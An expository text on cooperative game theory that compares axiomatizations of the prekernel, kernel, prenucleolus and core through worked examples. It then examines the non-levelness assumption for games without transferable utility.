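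If we leave out any one of the six axioms, some other solution satisfies the remaining five. Most of the examples in the table come from *The prenucleolus and the prekernel for games with communication structures* (Khmelnitskaya and Sudhölter, 2013), which extends Peleg's theorem to games in which only connected players can cooperate.

| Axiom left out | Another solution that satisfies the rest | Example |
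|---|---|---|
| Non-emptiness | The empty set for every game | No payoff in game A |
| Efficiency | All payoff vectors with equal surpluses, including wasteful ones | (2, 1, 0) in game A, which wastes 3 units |
| Covariance | Equal division | (2, 2, 2) in game A |
| Equal treatment | Every preimputation | (6, 0, 0) in game A |
| Consistency | The prekernel together with the Shapley value | (2.5, 2, 1.5) in game A, besides (3, 2, 1) |
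| Converse consistency | The prenucleolus | Only (½, ½, ½, ½) in the glove market |

At (2, 1, 0), every pair of players in game A has an excess of 1, so all surpluses are equal even though half the money is not distributed. The prekernel and the Shapley value agree on two-player games, so any preimputation that passes the pairwise tests is in the prekernel. The union of the two solutions is therefore conversely consistent.

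The last row requires at least four potential players. Kleppe, Reijnierse and Sudhölter (2013) point out in *Axiomatizations of symmetrically weighted solutions* that with only three, the prekernel of every game is a single point. A non-empty solution inside the prekernel must then be the prekernel itself, so converse consistency follows from the other axioms.

### What the axioms assume about two players

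Suppose that player 1 can earn 2 alone, player 2 can earn nothing alone, and together they earn 4. The axioms lead to the division (3, 1). Equal treatment alone does not exclude the equal split (2, 2), because the players are not in equal positions, and player 1 would do no better by leaving. Covariance lets us subtract 2 from what player 1 earns, both alone and in the pair, which puts the players in equal positions. They then split the remaining 2 equally, and adding back player 1's 2 gives (3, 1).

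Two different situations can have these worths. In one, player 1 has a pension of 2 that he keeps whatever he does, and the two players can earn 2 more by working together. The division (3, 1) is then hard to dispute. In the other, player 1 has a job that pays 2 and must give it up to join a project that earns 4. Here (2, 2) is also reasonable. A solution depends only on the worths, so it must give the same answer in both situations, and covariance makes that answer (3, 1).

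This argument was missing from our comparison of (3, 2, 1) with the equal split in game A. At (2, 2, 2), no player has an outside option worth more than 2. Under covariance, player 1 still gets credit for his better outside options, as if they were income he brought with him. Anyone who thinks an unused outside option should not raise a player's payoff should reject this axiom.

Equal treatment is easier to accept, but we may not always want it. Orshan and Sudhölter mention bankruptcies in which the law ranks some creditors above others. They study nonsymmetric prekernels, which need not treat equal players equally but must assign exactly one payoff vector to every two-player game. The other five axioms stay the same.

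One such solution ranks the players and gives the higher-ranked player in each pair everything the pair gains beyond its outside options. If the ranking in game A is 1, 2, 3, the result is (4, 2, 0). Player 1 gets the most that any core payoff gives him, and player 2 gets the most he can after that.

There is less freedom when the outside options add up to more than the pair shares, as they do for every pair in game B. Guni Orshan proved in 1994 that a nonsymmetric prekernel must split such a shortage equally, because any other division leaves some games without a payoff. It can also give strange results in games that do have one. Take four players, and let a coalition have worth −1 if it contains both 3 and 4, and worth 0 otherwise. If player 1 bears three quarters of the shortage in every pair he belongs to, and other pairs split theirs equally, then the solution contains

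(−½, 0, −¼, −¼).

Player 1 pays half of the cost although he makes no difference to any coalition.

We can also let the solution contain more than one payoff vector in two-player games. Sudhölter and Peleg (2000), in *The Positive Prekernel of a Cooperative Game*, define the positive prekernel as the set of preimputations at which, for every pair of players, the two surpluses are equal or neither is positive. Negative surpluses need not be equal, because they give nobody a reason to complain. The positive prekernel contains both the core and the prekernel, and it satisfies all of Peleg's axioms except equal treatment.

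Sudhölter and Peleg characterise it, for a pool of at least three potential players, by converse consistency and five other axioms:

- non-emptiness;
- anonymity, which means that the players' names do not matter;
- reasonableness, which means that each player gets at least the smallest and at most the largest amount he adds to any coalition;
- weak consistency, which is consistency for subgroups of one or two players;
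- in two-player games, the solution contains every imputation.

The next table shows how different rules for two players, combined with the same two consistency axioms, lead to different solutions. The gain is what the two players share beyond their outside options.

| Rule for two players | Solution for all games | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split any gain or shortage equally | Prekernel | (3, 2, 1) | (4, 14, 24) |
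| Ignore outside options and split everything equally | Equal division | (2, 2, 2) | (14, 14, 14) |
| Give the gain to the higher-ranked player, split a shortage equally | A nonsymmetric prekernel | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 14, 24) |
| Allow any division of a gain, split a shortage equally | Positive prekernel | The whole core | (4, 14, 24) |
| Allow any division of a gain, none of a shortage | Core | The whole core | Nothing |

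The prekernel and the core therefore have the same structure but differ in their rule for two players. The case for the prekernel over the core depends on whether we want a solution to choose among the divisions of a two-player game that neither player would leave.

### The core's axioms

Peleg's axioms for the core on balanced games are non-emptiness, individual rationality, consistency and superadditivity of the solution. This last axiom, a weaker form of additivity, requires that adding a solution payoff of one game to a solution payoff of another gives a solution payoff of the summed game.

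Individual rationality and consistency are enough to keep a solution inside the core. Albizuri and Sudhölter give the argument, which we can state in two steps:

1. Suppose that the players receive less than v(N) in total. In the reduced game of any single player i, his worth is what is left of v(N) after the others have received their payoffs. This is more than x_i, so individual rationality fails there.
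2. Suppose that some coalition S has a positive excess. Take a player i in S and a player j outside it. In the reduced game of i and j, player i can hire the rest of S and keep v(S) minus their payoffs, which is more than x_i. Individual rationality fails again.

Superadditivity then forces the solution to contain the whole core. Take the core payoff (4, 1, 1) in game A, and write the game as a sum of two others:

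| Coalition | Game A | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| any player alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the first part, every pair earns exactly what (4, 1, 1) gives it. Players 1 and 2 must together get at least 5 of the 6 units, so player 3 gets at most 1. In the same way, player 2 gets at most 1 and player 1 at most 4. These limits add up to 6, so the core contains only (4, 1, 1). In the second part, nobody may get less than 0 and the total is 0, so the core contains only (0, 0, 0). A non-empty solution inside the core must include these two payoffs, and by superadditivity it must also include their sum in game A.

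The same construction works for any core payoff of a balanced game with three or more players. For two players, we add a third who contributes nothing and gets nothing, find the core of the larger game, and use consistency to return to the original pair. The theorem needs three potential players for this step.

It follows that no non-empty solution that selects only part of the core can be superadditive on all balanced games. The prekernel is not superadditive either, as a simpler example shows. In each of two three-player games, all players together earn 6. In the first, players 1 and 2 can also earn 6 without player 3, and every other smaller coalition earns nothing. In the second, all smaller coalitions earn nothing. The prekernel payoffs are (3, 3, 0) and (2, 2, 2). Their sum, (5, 5, 2), is not in the prekernel of the sum of the two games.

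In the combined game, players 1 and 2 earn 6 together, all three earn 12, and every other coalition earns nothing. At (5, 5, 2), players 1 and 2 would lose a total of 4 by leaving together, while player 3 would lose only 2 by leaving alone. So player 3 has the stronger position. The prekernel payoff is (4.5, 4.5, 3), where both losses equal 3.

If the two games are separate businesses, player 3 gains from combining the negotiations. Players 1 and 2 do not need him in the first business, but once the negotiations are combined, leaving him means losing the second business too. Superadditivity rules out this gain. This restriction is reasonable if the businesses are separate, but it is not a reason to reject the prekernel when the players bargain over everything at once.

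Covariance is a much weaker condition on sums because it only concerns adding a game in which cooperation achieves nothing, meaning that every coalition earns just the sum of what its members earn alone. The prekernel satisfies it because nobody can use this added income as a threat.

A game is totally balanced if it and its restriction to each coalition have non-empty cores. Driessen reports Peleg's results that, on this class, both the core and its intersection with the prekernel satisfy non-emptiness, individual rationality, weak consistency and converse consistency. Adding superadditivity to these axioms characterises the core, while adding covariance and equal treatment characterises the intersection. The core is also covariant, so superadditivity and equal treatment are the axioms that distinguish the two solutions.

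Weak consistency replaces consistency because a larger reduced game may not be totally balanced. For example, in the glove market's reduced game without player 4, players 1 and 2 earn less together than separately, so the game between them has an empty core.

Peleg's 1993 axioms for the core on this class, also called market games, also included weak symmetry. *A Note on an Axiomatization of the Core of Market Games* (Sudhölter and Peleg, 2002) uses a four-player game to show that this axiom is unnecessary if there are at least four potential players.

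### The same axioms with another reduced game

The first four axioms concern individual games or games that differ only in their units and fixed incomes. The two consistency axioms also depend on a particular reduced game. Kleppe and colleagues show how much the choice of reduced game matters by weighting coalitions differently when they compare excesses. A common choice is to divide each excess by the coalition's size, which leads to the per capita prekernel.

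In the combined game from the last example, the per capita prekernel payoff is (5, 5, 2). If players 1 and 2 leave, they lose 4 in total, or 2 each, and player 3 also loses 2 by leaving. This payoff happens to equal the sum of the two separate payoffs.

Kleppe and colleagues prove that Peleg's six axioms characterise such a solution once we change the reduced game to match the weights. The weights may depend on a coalition's size but not on which players it contains, because that would violate equal treatment.

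The new reduced game changes what a player has to pay his partners. In the Davis–Maschler game, player 1 pays player 2 his full payoff of 5 and keeps 1 of the 6 units. In the per capita version, the two share their loss equally, so player 1 keeps 3. Players 1 and 3 share 7. Their outside options are 3 and 0, and splitting the remaining 4 equally gives them 5 and 2.

The prekernel and the per capita prekernel give the same answer for two players, because each smaller coalition then has one member. The six axioms therefore support the prekernel over the per capita prekernel only if we have already decided that partners must receive their full payoffs. That requirement seems right when a partner can return to his old payoff at any time, but less so when players leave together and share the consequences.

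Calvo and Gutiérrez (1996), in *A prekernel characterization by means of stability properties*, offer a characterisation based on stability.

### One payoff or all of them

The prenucleolus has axioms much like the prekernel's. Arkady Sobolev proved in 1975 that, if the pool of potential players is infinite, it is the only solution that is covariant, anonymous, consistent and single-valued, meaning that it assigns exactly one payoff vector to every game. Orshan showed in 1993 that equal treatment can replace anonymity.

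Efficiency is not on the list because it follows from the other axioms. Doubling the worth of a one-player game with worth 0 leaves the game unchanged, so covariance requires the payoff to equal its own double, which makes it 0. Covariance then implies that the player in any one-player game gets exactly his worth. If we reduce a larger game to one player, consistency gives him exactly what is left of v(N) after the others have received their payoffs, so all the payoffs add up to v(N).

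Sobolev's uniqueness proof is much harder than Peleg's. Covariance allows us to shift the game so that its prenucleolus gives everyone 0. Sobolev then constructs a larger game with three properties:

- Its players include all the original ones, and its grand coalition earns 0.
- For any two players, we can rearrange the players so that one takes the other's place and no worth changes.
- If everyone gets 0, the reduced game on the original players is the original game.

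By anonymity, all players in the larger game get the same payoff, which must be 0. By consistency, the original players also get 0 in their own game. The construction may need many additional players, which is why the pool must be infinite. Khmelnitskaya and Sudhölter report that the theorem fails for any finite pool of four or more. So to apply Sobolev's theorem to four people, we have to accept the axioms for groups of any size, while Peleg's theorem requires them only for games among those four.

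With Orshan's change, both solutions satisfy covariance, equal treatment and consistency. Adding single-valuedness singles out the prenucleolus, while adding non-emptiness, efficiency and converse consistency singles out the prekernel. In their 2003 paper, Orshan and Sudhölter describe converse consistency as a maximality principle, and the proof of Peleg's theorem shows why: any solution that satisfies the other five axioms lies inside the prekernel. The prekernel also satisfies those five, so it is the largest such solution.

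One might expect the prenucleolus to be the smallest, since it is a single point of the prekernel, but Orshan and Sudhölter show that it is not. They construct a solution that satisfies the same five axioms but does not always contain the prenucleolus. Their example has four players in a circle:

- two neighbours earn 1,
- all four players earn 0,
- every other coalition has worth −2.

By symmetry, the prenucleolus gives everyone 0. The prekernel also contains (t, −t, t, −t) for every t between −1 and 1, because any two neighbours still get 0 in total. The new solution contains only the two extremes, (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). Players in opposite seats contribute the same and get the same, so the new solution satisfies equal treatment. The five axioms therefore give no reason to prefer the middle of the segment.

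### How persuasive is converse consistency?

If a group accepts a division, consistency requires each subgroup to accept its part of it. Converse consistency requires the group to accept a division if every pair accepts its part, though pairwise acceptance is a weaker reason than it may seem.

The division (0, 0, 1, 1) in the glove market passes every pairwise test. Player 1's outside option against player 3 is 0 only because player 4 receives 1, and player 3's is 1 only because player 2 receives nothing. Each of the four pairs with one left and one right glove can therefore confirm an unequal division that depends on the other three pairs.

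The maximality principle is easier to defend. On this view, the prekernel lists every division that some solution satisfying the other five axioms would allow, but does not recommend each one. Choosing among them requires other considerations, so the theorem is a weaker argument for any particular division in a large prekernel.

The converse reduced game property makes no difference when the prekernel is a single point, as it is in every three-player game and every convex game, because the other five axioms already require a non-empty solution inside the prekernel. For these games, the case for the prekernel depends mainly on covariance and the Davis–Maschler reduced game, and a critic who accepts both has little reason to object. In the glove market, the same critic can accept the other five axioms and still insist on an equal split.

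## Why do these axioms not single out the kernel itself?

Davis and Maschler proposed the kernel, but Peleg's axioms characterise the prekernel. The axioms do not characterise the kernel even on superadditive games, where the two sets coincide, because the kernel can violate consistency when the game is superadditive.

The superadditive game B has the kernel payoff (4, 14, 24). In the reduced game of players 1 and 2 at this payoff, the pair is worth 18, player 1 alone is worth 6, and player 2 alone is worth 16. Since 6 + 16 = 22, no division of the 18 gives both players at least what they are worth alone, so the reduced game has no imputations and its kernel is empty. Its prekernel is (4, 14), which gives each player 2 less than he is worth alone.

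The obstacle is individual rationality, the requirement that separates the kernel from the prekernel. In game B, player 1 can earn nothing alone, so a payoff of 4 is individually rational. In the reduced game, his worth alone rises to 6 because it includes what he can earn by hiring player 3, so the same payoff is no longer individually rational. As in the glove market, the reduced game is also no longer superadditive.

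A solution that is both individually rational and consistent must lie in the core, as we saw with the core's axioms. Game B's core is empty, so no individually rational solution that assigns a payoff to game B can be consistent.

In a game with three or more players, a kernel payoff passes the test for every pair exactly when it is in the core. If the payoff is outside the core, then by the same argument some pair's payoffs are not an imputation of its reduced game. If it is in the core, no surplus is positive and the two players in each pair have equal surpluses against each other, so every pair passes.

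The kernel violates only one of the six axioms, consistency, on the class of games with at least one imputation. It satisfies converse consistency because if a payoff's restriction to each pair of players is in the kernel of that pair's reduced game, then the payoff is in the core and has equal surpluses, so it is in the kernel.

We could try to keep the superadditive games and apply consistency only when the reduced game is also superadditive. The usual definition is stricter. For example, Meinhardt's *On the Replication of the Pre-Kernel and Related Solutions* (2023) requires every reduced game to belong to the class under study, so even the prekernel fails consistency on superadditive games. The weaker version, however, does not exclude enough payoffs outside the kernel. In game B, (5, 14, 23) is not in the kernel because player 2 has a surplus of 3 against player 1, while player 1 has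 a surplus of only 2 against player 2. But the outside options of every pair add up to more than the pair's total payoff, so no pair has a superadditive reduced game and the weaker axiom never applies to this payoff vector.

### Capping the outside options

Another remedy is to change the reduced game so that it always has an imputation. Chris Snijders did this for the nucleolus in 1995. In his version, a single player's worth is the smaller of that player's outside option and payoff in x, while larger coalitions keep their Davis–Maschler worths. Kleppe and colleagues call this the imputation saving reduced game. With this change, Sobolev's axioms for the prenucleolus characterise the nucleolus on games that have imputations, again with an infinite pool of potential players.

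The kernel satisfies this form of consistency too. But it loses converse consistency, as players 1 and 2 in game B show.

| Payoffs in game B | Reduced game of players 1 and 2 | 1 alone | 2 alone | Together | Equal split of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 14, 24) | Davis–Maschler | 6 | 16 | 18 | 4 and 14 |
| (4, 14, 24) | Capped | 4 | 14 | 18 | 4 and 14 |
| (5, 14, 23) | Davis–Maschler | 7 | 17 | 19 | 4.5 and 14.5 |
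| (5, 14, 23) | Capped | 5 | 14 | 19 | 5 and 14 |

In the Davis–Maschler game, player 1 gets too much at (5, 14, 23). For each pair of players, the cap reduces both outside options to the players' payoffs, so no surplus remains to split and the payoffs stay the same. This payoff vector therefore passes every pairwise test, but it is not in the kernel.

Kleppe and colleagues extend both Peleg's theorem and Sobolev's theorem to weighted excesses by matching the reduced game to the weights. For the weighted nucleolus, they also cap the worths of single players. All these results require symmetric weights, meaning that coalitions of the same size within a game have the same weight. Kleppe and colleagues give no such characterisation of the weighted kernel.

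### What a reduced game for the kernel must contain

The kernel allows unequal surpluses when the weaker player l gets exactly v({l}). A reduced game that keeps only outside options loses the information about whether l gets exactly this amount.

Game D differs from game B only in what the players can earn alone, which is now 5, 14 and 23. These amounts add up to 42, so (5, 14, 23) is the only imputation and therefore the kernel. At this payoff, every player still does better by hiring a partner than by working alone, so all outside options and all reduced games, capped or not, are the same as in game B. Yet (5, 14, 23) is in the kernel of game D but not of game B. So with either of these reduced games, the kernel cannot be both consistent and conversely consistent. A reduced game that gives it both properties must also use the players' original lone worths.

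Driessen and Hu (2013), in *An axiomatization of the kernel for TU games through reduced game monotonicity*, modify the two-player Davis–Maschler game so that it always has an imputation. They characterise the kernel by six axioms:

- non-emptiness;
- efficiency;
- covariance;
- equal treatment;
- reduced game monotonicity;
- reduced dominance.

The last two axioms are new and refer to the modified game. The other four determine the solution of every two-player game that has an imputation, by the same argument as in Peleg's proof. Each player gets what he could earn alone plus half of what remains. The modification ensures that every pair's reduced game has an imputation. Since none of these four axioms relates games with different numbers of players, the two new ones must connect pairs with larger groups, as consistency and its converse do for the prekernel.

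*Two axiomatizations of the kernel of TU games* returns to the more familiar pair of axioms, consistency for two players and converse consistency, and changes the reduced game instead. It does so in two ways:

- A player's lone worth comes from the difference between the players' positive surpluses.
- A player's lone worth is either the Davis–Maschler worth or comes from a two-person bankruptcy problem in which the claims are the positive surpluses. The constrained equal losses rule settles this problem. It takes the same amount off each claim but leaves nobody with less than zero. For example, claims of 8 and 2 on an estate of 4 get 4 and 0, because equal losses of 3 would leave the second claimant with −1.

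The constrained equal losses rule looks much like the definition of the kernel, which equalises surpluses unless that would give a player less than he can earn alone. This makes the characterisation less informative as a defence of the kernel. We can build a suitable reduced game for almost any solution that tests payoffs pair by pair and treats two-player games in the usual way. If a pair passes the solution's test, we set each player's lone worth equal to his payoff. If it fails, we lower one of the two worths by 1. Giving each player his lone worth and splitting the rest equally then reproduces the original payoffs for exactly those pairs that pass, so the solution is consistent for pairs and conversely consistent by construction.

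Axioms with the same names can support different solutions when the reduced game changes, as the weighted prekernels also show, so the choice of reduced game needs its own justification. The Davis–Maschler reduced game has one, because it assumes that any coalition can hire outsiders by paying them their agreed payoffs. If a worth is instead calculated from the players' surpluses against each other, it is harder to interpret as something a player could earn.

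Requiring every reduced game to have an imputation is reasonable if players can always leave and act on their own. But it does not explain why a player's individual worth should fall just because he and his partner cannot both have their outside options. The kernel's axioms therefore seem more tailored to their result than Peleg's, although they show exactly how the kernel differs from the prekernel.

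### When the two sets coincide

Peleg's theorem supports the kernel in games where the kernel equals the prekernel. The two sets are equal in all zero-monotonic games and in some others. They are also equal whenever both lie in the core, because the kernel's exception for a player who gets only what he could earn alone makes no difference there.

The kernel and prekernel coincide in every three-player game with a non-empty core, because each is then a single point in the core, where the two sets always agree. Suppose players 1 and 2 in game A quarrel when left to themselves, so that v(12) is −1 instead of 4. The game is no longer zero-monotonic, because they would earn more separately, but its kernel and prekernel both still consist of (2, 1.5, 2.5). The two sets can differ in a three-player game with an empty core. In game D, the kernel is (5, 14, 23), but the prekernel is (4, 14, 24), which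 gives player 1 less than the 5 he can earn alone. With four or more players, a non-empty core is not enough for this argument, because the kernel can also contain payoffs outside the core.

Even where the sets coincide, the axioms support the kernel only indirectly. The argument for (4, 14, 24) in game B depends on accepting (4, 14) when players 1 and 2 can earn 6 and 16 alone. Anyone who rejects that division as individually irrational cannot use this argument to justify the kernel payoff.

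### Which set is the real solution?

Iñarra and colleagues prefer the prekernel because it does not impose individual rationality, which in their view should follow from the game. Meinhardt does not separate the kernel from the prekernel. He calls the "(pre-)kernel" a standard of fairness because of its rich axiomatic foundation, but Peleg's axioms single out the prekernel.

The argument for the kernel is that the prekernel can require a player to pay a fee even when he could walk away and keep 0. In game C, players 1 and 2 earn 10 without player 3 and only 2 with him, and he pays a fee of 4 under the prekernel. If the pair could earn 100 without him, the fee would be 49. The fee rises as including him becomes worse for the others.

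If player 3 can leave, so can players 1 and 2. The kernel payoff (1, 1, 0) gives player 3 the 0 he could get by leaving, but gives players 1 and 2 less than the 10 they could earn by leaving together. The prekernel treats both options as threats that affect the division while everyone stays. If staying together is compulsory, the fee player 3 pays makes sense as compensation for the 8 units the others lose because of his presence. Otherwise, the group of three should not form. Players 1 and 2 would earn 10 and, being in equal positions, get 5 each, while player 3 would get 0. Both the kernel and the prekernel allow this outcome if each group divides only its own worth.

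Individuals can still have a right to leave that groups lack. For example, a partnership contract might let any partner resign but forbid two of them from setting up a rival firm. The kernel suits such a case better than the prekernel, though its surpluses then depend on coalitions that the contract forbids.

Splitting into groups does not restore consistency completely. Once players have split, we can fix the payoffs outside one group and compare the group's possible kernel payoffs with the kernel of its reduced game. Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze proved in 1974 that the corresponding sets are equal for the core and the nucleolus. *The kernel, the bargaining set and the reduced game* (Chang and Kan, 1992) gives an example in which the reduced game's kernel is strictly larger, so some of its payoffs, combined with the fixed payoffs, are not in the kernel of the whole game. The paper also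 gives conditions under which the two sets are equal.

The prekernel can go badly wrong without individual rationality if we weight the excesses unevenly. Kleppe and colleagues take five players who earn nothing in any coalition. They give weight 7 to the coalitions of two players from {1, 2, 3} and one from {4, 5}, and weight 1 to all others. The weighted prekernel then contains

(−2t, −2t, −2t, 3t, 3t)

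for every t ≥ 0, so players 1, 2 and 3 may owe the other two any amount, although there is nothing to divide. The weighted kernel contains only the payoff of 0 for everyone. Kleppe and colleagues prove that the prekernel is bounded for all symmetric weights, including the equal weights of the ordinary prekernel. The fee in game C is therefore limited by the worths of the game, but nothing in Peleg's axioms requires it to be small.

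Newer axiomatic work also starts from the prekernel. *The quasi prekernel for cooperative games* (2026) introduces a solution that contains the prekernel and characterises this new solution by reduced game properties. The two solutions coincide on simple games (those in which every coalition either wins or loses), except possibly on balanced simple games where no player can win alone.

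## What is non-levelness, and why do axiomatic studies assume it?

In every game so far, the members of a coalition could divide their earnings in any way they liked, but many benefits can't be divided this way. Bhattacharya contrasts two couples. One lives together and pools its income, so either partner can compensate the other for a loss. The other has just started dating. Each partner enjoys the evening to some degree, and neither can transfer any of that enjoyment to the other.

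The dating couple has to be modeled as a game without transferable utility, but most axiomatic work on such games assumes a condition called non-levelness, which this game violates.

### Games without transferable utility

In an NTU game, each coalition S has a set V(S) of payoff vectors, with one payoff per member, that its members can secure. The set is closed and nonempty, and it does not contain every possible payoff vector. If it contains a vector, it also contains every vector that gives nobody more, so players can always discard payoff. The vectors in V(S) that give every member at least what he could get alone form a bounded set.

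A TU game is the special case in which V(S) consists of all vectors x with x(S) ≤ v(S). For the dating couple, suppose each person gets 0 alone and up to 2 from an evening together. Then V(12) consists of all vectors x with x1 ≤ 2 and x2 ≤ 2. On a graph, its boundary is a right-angled corner, whereas the boundary for a couple sharing an income is a sloping line.

A coalition S can improve on x if V(S) contains a vector that gives every member of S more than x does. The core consists of the vectors in V(N) on which no coalition can improve. Gillies had defined the core only for games with side payments, and Aumann (1961) extended it to games without them in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*. In a TU game, this definition gives the usual core, because a coalition with a positive excess can divide that excess among all its members.

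In other games, it matters that everyone has to gain. For example, the vector (1, 2) is in the core of the dating game. Person 1 would prefer (2, 2), which is just as good for person 2, but person 2 cannot get more than 2, so they cannot both gain.

The Davis–Maschler reduced game on a subgroup T also carries over. Write (y, x_Q) for the vector that gives some players the payoffs y and pays the players in Q according to x. Then

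V_T(T) = {y : (y, x_{N \ T}) is in V(N)},

V_T(S) = {y : (y, x_Q) is in V(S ∪ Q) for some Q ⊆ N \ T} for every smaller coalition S in T.

As in TU games, only the smaller coalitions can choose which outsiders to hire.

### The condition

An NTU game is non-leveled if, for every coalition S and every x on the boundary of V(S), every other vector y that gives no member more than x does is in the interior of V(S). At an interior vector, all the members could get a little more. The condition therefore means that whenever some member can gain without another losing, all members can gain.

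Every TU game satisfies non-levelness. If one member of a coalition can gain 1 unit while the others lose nothing, he can keep half and divide the rest among them, so that everyone gains. The boundary of the coalition's feasible payoffs may be straight, as it is in a TU game, but it must slope, so that one player's payoff cannot change along it while everyone else's stays the same.

Serrano and Shimomura give another example, an exchange economy in which everyone always prefers more of every good. Suppose one allocation is better than another for trader 1 and no worse for anyone else. Starting from the better allocation, trader 1 can give each of the others a tiny amount of some good. The others are then better off than in the worse allocation, and so is trader 1 if the gifts are small enough.

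Hedonic games violate non-levelness. In a hedonic game, each player cares only about who else is in his group and gets a fixed payoff from belonging to it, so V(S) contains all vectors that give each member of S at most his fixed payoff. In the dating game, which is hedonic, (2, 2) and (1, 2) are both on the boundary of V(12), although (2, 2) gives person 1 more and person 2 the same. Bhattacharya notes that researchers have studied hedonic games extensively, especially for matching problems.

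He finds the same difficulty in voting. Suppose a majority of the judges can choose the winner of a gymnastics competition. Each judge's satisfaction depends on the result, and a judge whose favourite wins cannot transfer any of his satisfaction to the others.

### What the condition protects

Without non-levelness, the core can be inconsistent. In game E, three players together can get up to 1 each, and any smaller coalition can secure only 0 for each of its members. The vector (1, 0, 0) is in the core because the three players cannot all gain when player 1 already gets the most he can, and no smaller coalition can give anyone more than 0.

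In the reduced game of players 2 and 3, the pair can have any payoffs (y2, y3) for which (1, y2, y3) is in V(123), including (1, 1). Both players prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0), so (0, 0) is not in the core of the reduced game.

The core can be inconsistent even at a payoff vector that wastes nothing, unlike (1, 0, 0), which throws away two units that could be given out without making anyone worse off. In game F, the three players together can divide 2 units of money freely. Players 1 and 2 can also leave together, in which case each gets up to 1 but cannot transfer any of it. Every other coalition has a total of 0 to divide.

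The division (1, ½, ½) is in the core of game F. Player 2 could double his payoff by leaving with player 1, but player 1 would still get 1 and so has no reason to join him. In the reduced game of players 2 and 3, however, player 2 can get player 1's cooperation by giving him exactly 1. Player 2 can therefore secure 1 by himself, which is more than the ½ he gets in this division.

In both examples, some players gain in the reduced game while the outsiders they rely on are no better or worse off. This is enough for an improvement in the reduced game, but an improvement in the original game requires everyone involved to gain. Non-levelness removes this difference. Suppose that x is in the core and that a coalition S can improve on it in some reduced game with the help of outsiders Q. Then S ∪ Q can make the members of S better off without making Q worse off, so by non-levelness it can make all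 its members better off. This contradicts x being in the core, so the core is consistent on non-leveled games.

### How the assumption became standard

Peleg used this fact in *An axiomatization of the core of cooperative games without side payments* (1985). His theorem covers non-leveled games with a non-empty core. If there are at least three potential players, the core is the only solution on these games that satisfies non-emptiness, individual rationality, consistency and converse consistency. If the pool of potential players is infinite, converse consistency is not needed.

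Unlike Peleg's theorem for balanced TU games, this theorem does not need superadditivity, because the larger class contains more games in which the solution must be non-empty.

Individual rationality and consistency keep a solution inside the core, by the same argument as for TU games. Albizuri and Sudhölter adapt Peleg's proof that the solution must contain the whole core. Suppose that two players can divide 10 units and that each earns 0 alone. To show that the solution contains (5, 5), we add a third player who contributes nothing, and we let the original pair do slightly better without him than with him, except at (5, 5):

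1. With the newcomer, the pair can still have (7, 3) while he gets 0. Without him, the pair can reach about (7.67, 3).
2. By non-levelness, player 1 can pass on a little of this gain, so both players prefer to drop the newcomer.
3. The same happens at every division except (5, 5), and also whenever the newcomer gets more than 0. The core of the larger game therefore contains only (5, 5, 0).
4. A non-empty solution inside the core must contain this vector. Once the newcomer has received his 0, the reduced game of the first two players is the original game, so by consistency the solution contains (5, 5) there.

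The larger game is not a TU game, because the pair's gain from dropping the newcomer depends on how the two divide their payoff, so the argument does not work within the class of TU games. Converse consistency completes the proof for games with more than two players.

Aumann also assumed non-levelness in 1985, when he characterised the Shapley NTU value, which extends the Shapley value to NTU games. Sudhölter and Zarzuelo (2013), in *Extending the Nash solution to choice problems with reference points*, list his axioms as non-emptiness, efficiency, a conditional form of additivity, unanimity, independence of the units of payoff and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Like the NTU prekernel, the Shapley NTU value relies on local exchange rates. The slope of the boundary at an efficient payoff vector gives the amount one player must give up for another to gain a unit, and these rates let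 us treat the game as if payoff were transferable. Where the boundary is level, a player can give up payoff without anyone else gaining, so there is no useful rate. If V(N) is convex and smooth, non-levelness ensures that every rate is positive.

Later authors also assumed non-levelness. Koichi Tadenuma's 1992 axioms for the core, which use Moulin's reduced game, apply only to non-leveled games. Albizuri and Sudhölter include non-levelness in their definition of an NTU game and call this customary.

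Non-levelness also matters for results that involve no axioms. The bargaining set of a convex TU game equals its core. In *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games*, Peleg and Sudhölter extend this result to ordinal convex games, but the extension requires non-levelness. In an ordinal convex game, if two coalitions can each secure their members' payoffs in a given payoff vector, then so can their union or their intersection.

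Their counterexample has a simple version with three players. Alone, a player can get at most −1, and in any larger coalition each member can get at most 0. At (0, −1, −1), players 2 and 3 could both gain by leaving together, so the vector is not in the core. But it is in the bargaining set. If player 2 objects against player 1 by making player 3 an offer, that offer can't exceed 0, and player 1 can match it while keeping his own 0 because he and player 3 can both get 0 together.

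### Does non-levelness bring transfers back in?

Bhattacharya objects that when non-levelness is assumed, "some transferability of pay-off is implicitly smuggled in" to a model meant for situations without it. If one player's gain can always become a gain for everybody, the players must be able to transfer some payoff. The theorems that assume non-levelness therefore give no axiomatic support to the core of a hedonic game. He uses the dating game to show that the core of a hedonic game can be inconsistent under both Davis and Maschler's reduced game and Moulin's.

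One defence of non-levelness is that it requires very little transferability. A game could be non-leveled even if player 1 had to give up 1,000 units for player 2 to gain one. Bhattacharya quotes the economists Alfred Galichon, Scott Kominers and Simon Weber, who distinguish such inefficient transfers from no transfers at all. Non-levelness suits marriage, because couples can exchange favours or rearrange their time, even if a favour burdens one partner more than it benefits the other. It does not suit school choice, where the rules often forbid any transfer.

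Non-levelness also removes an ambiguity in the definition of the core. Without it, the core depends on whether a coalition can object only when all its members gain, or also when some gain and none lose. In game E, (1, 0, 0) is in the core under the first definition but not the second.

One might then treat a game without transfers as the limit of games in which transfers are very inefficient. This works for some purposes, but not for reduced games. Suppose that players 1 and 2 in game F can pass payoff to each other after leaving, but only a small fraction ε of what one gives up reaches the other. The division

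(1 + ε/2, ½, ½ − ε/2)

is then in the core, and it approaches (1, ½, ½) as ε shrinks. To hire player 1 at this price, player 2 must give up half a unit, so his outside option is ½ for every positive ε. In the limit, player 1 costs exactly 1, player 2 gives up nothing, and the outside option jumps to 1. Results about reduced games therefore do not carry over automatically when transfers become impossible.

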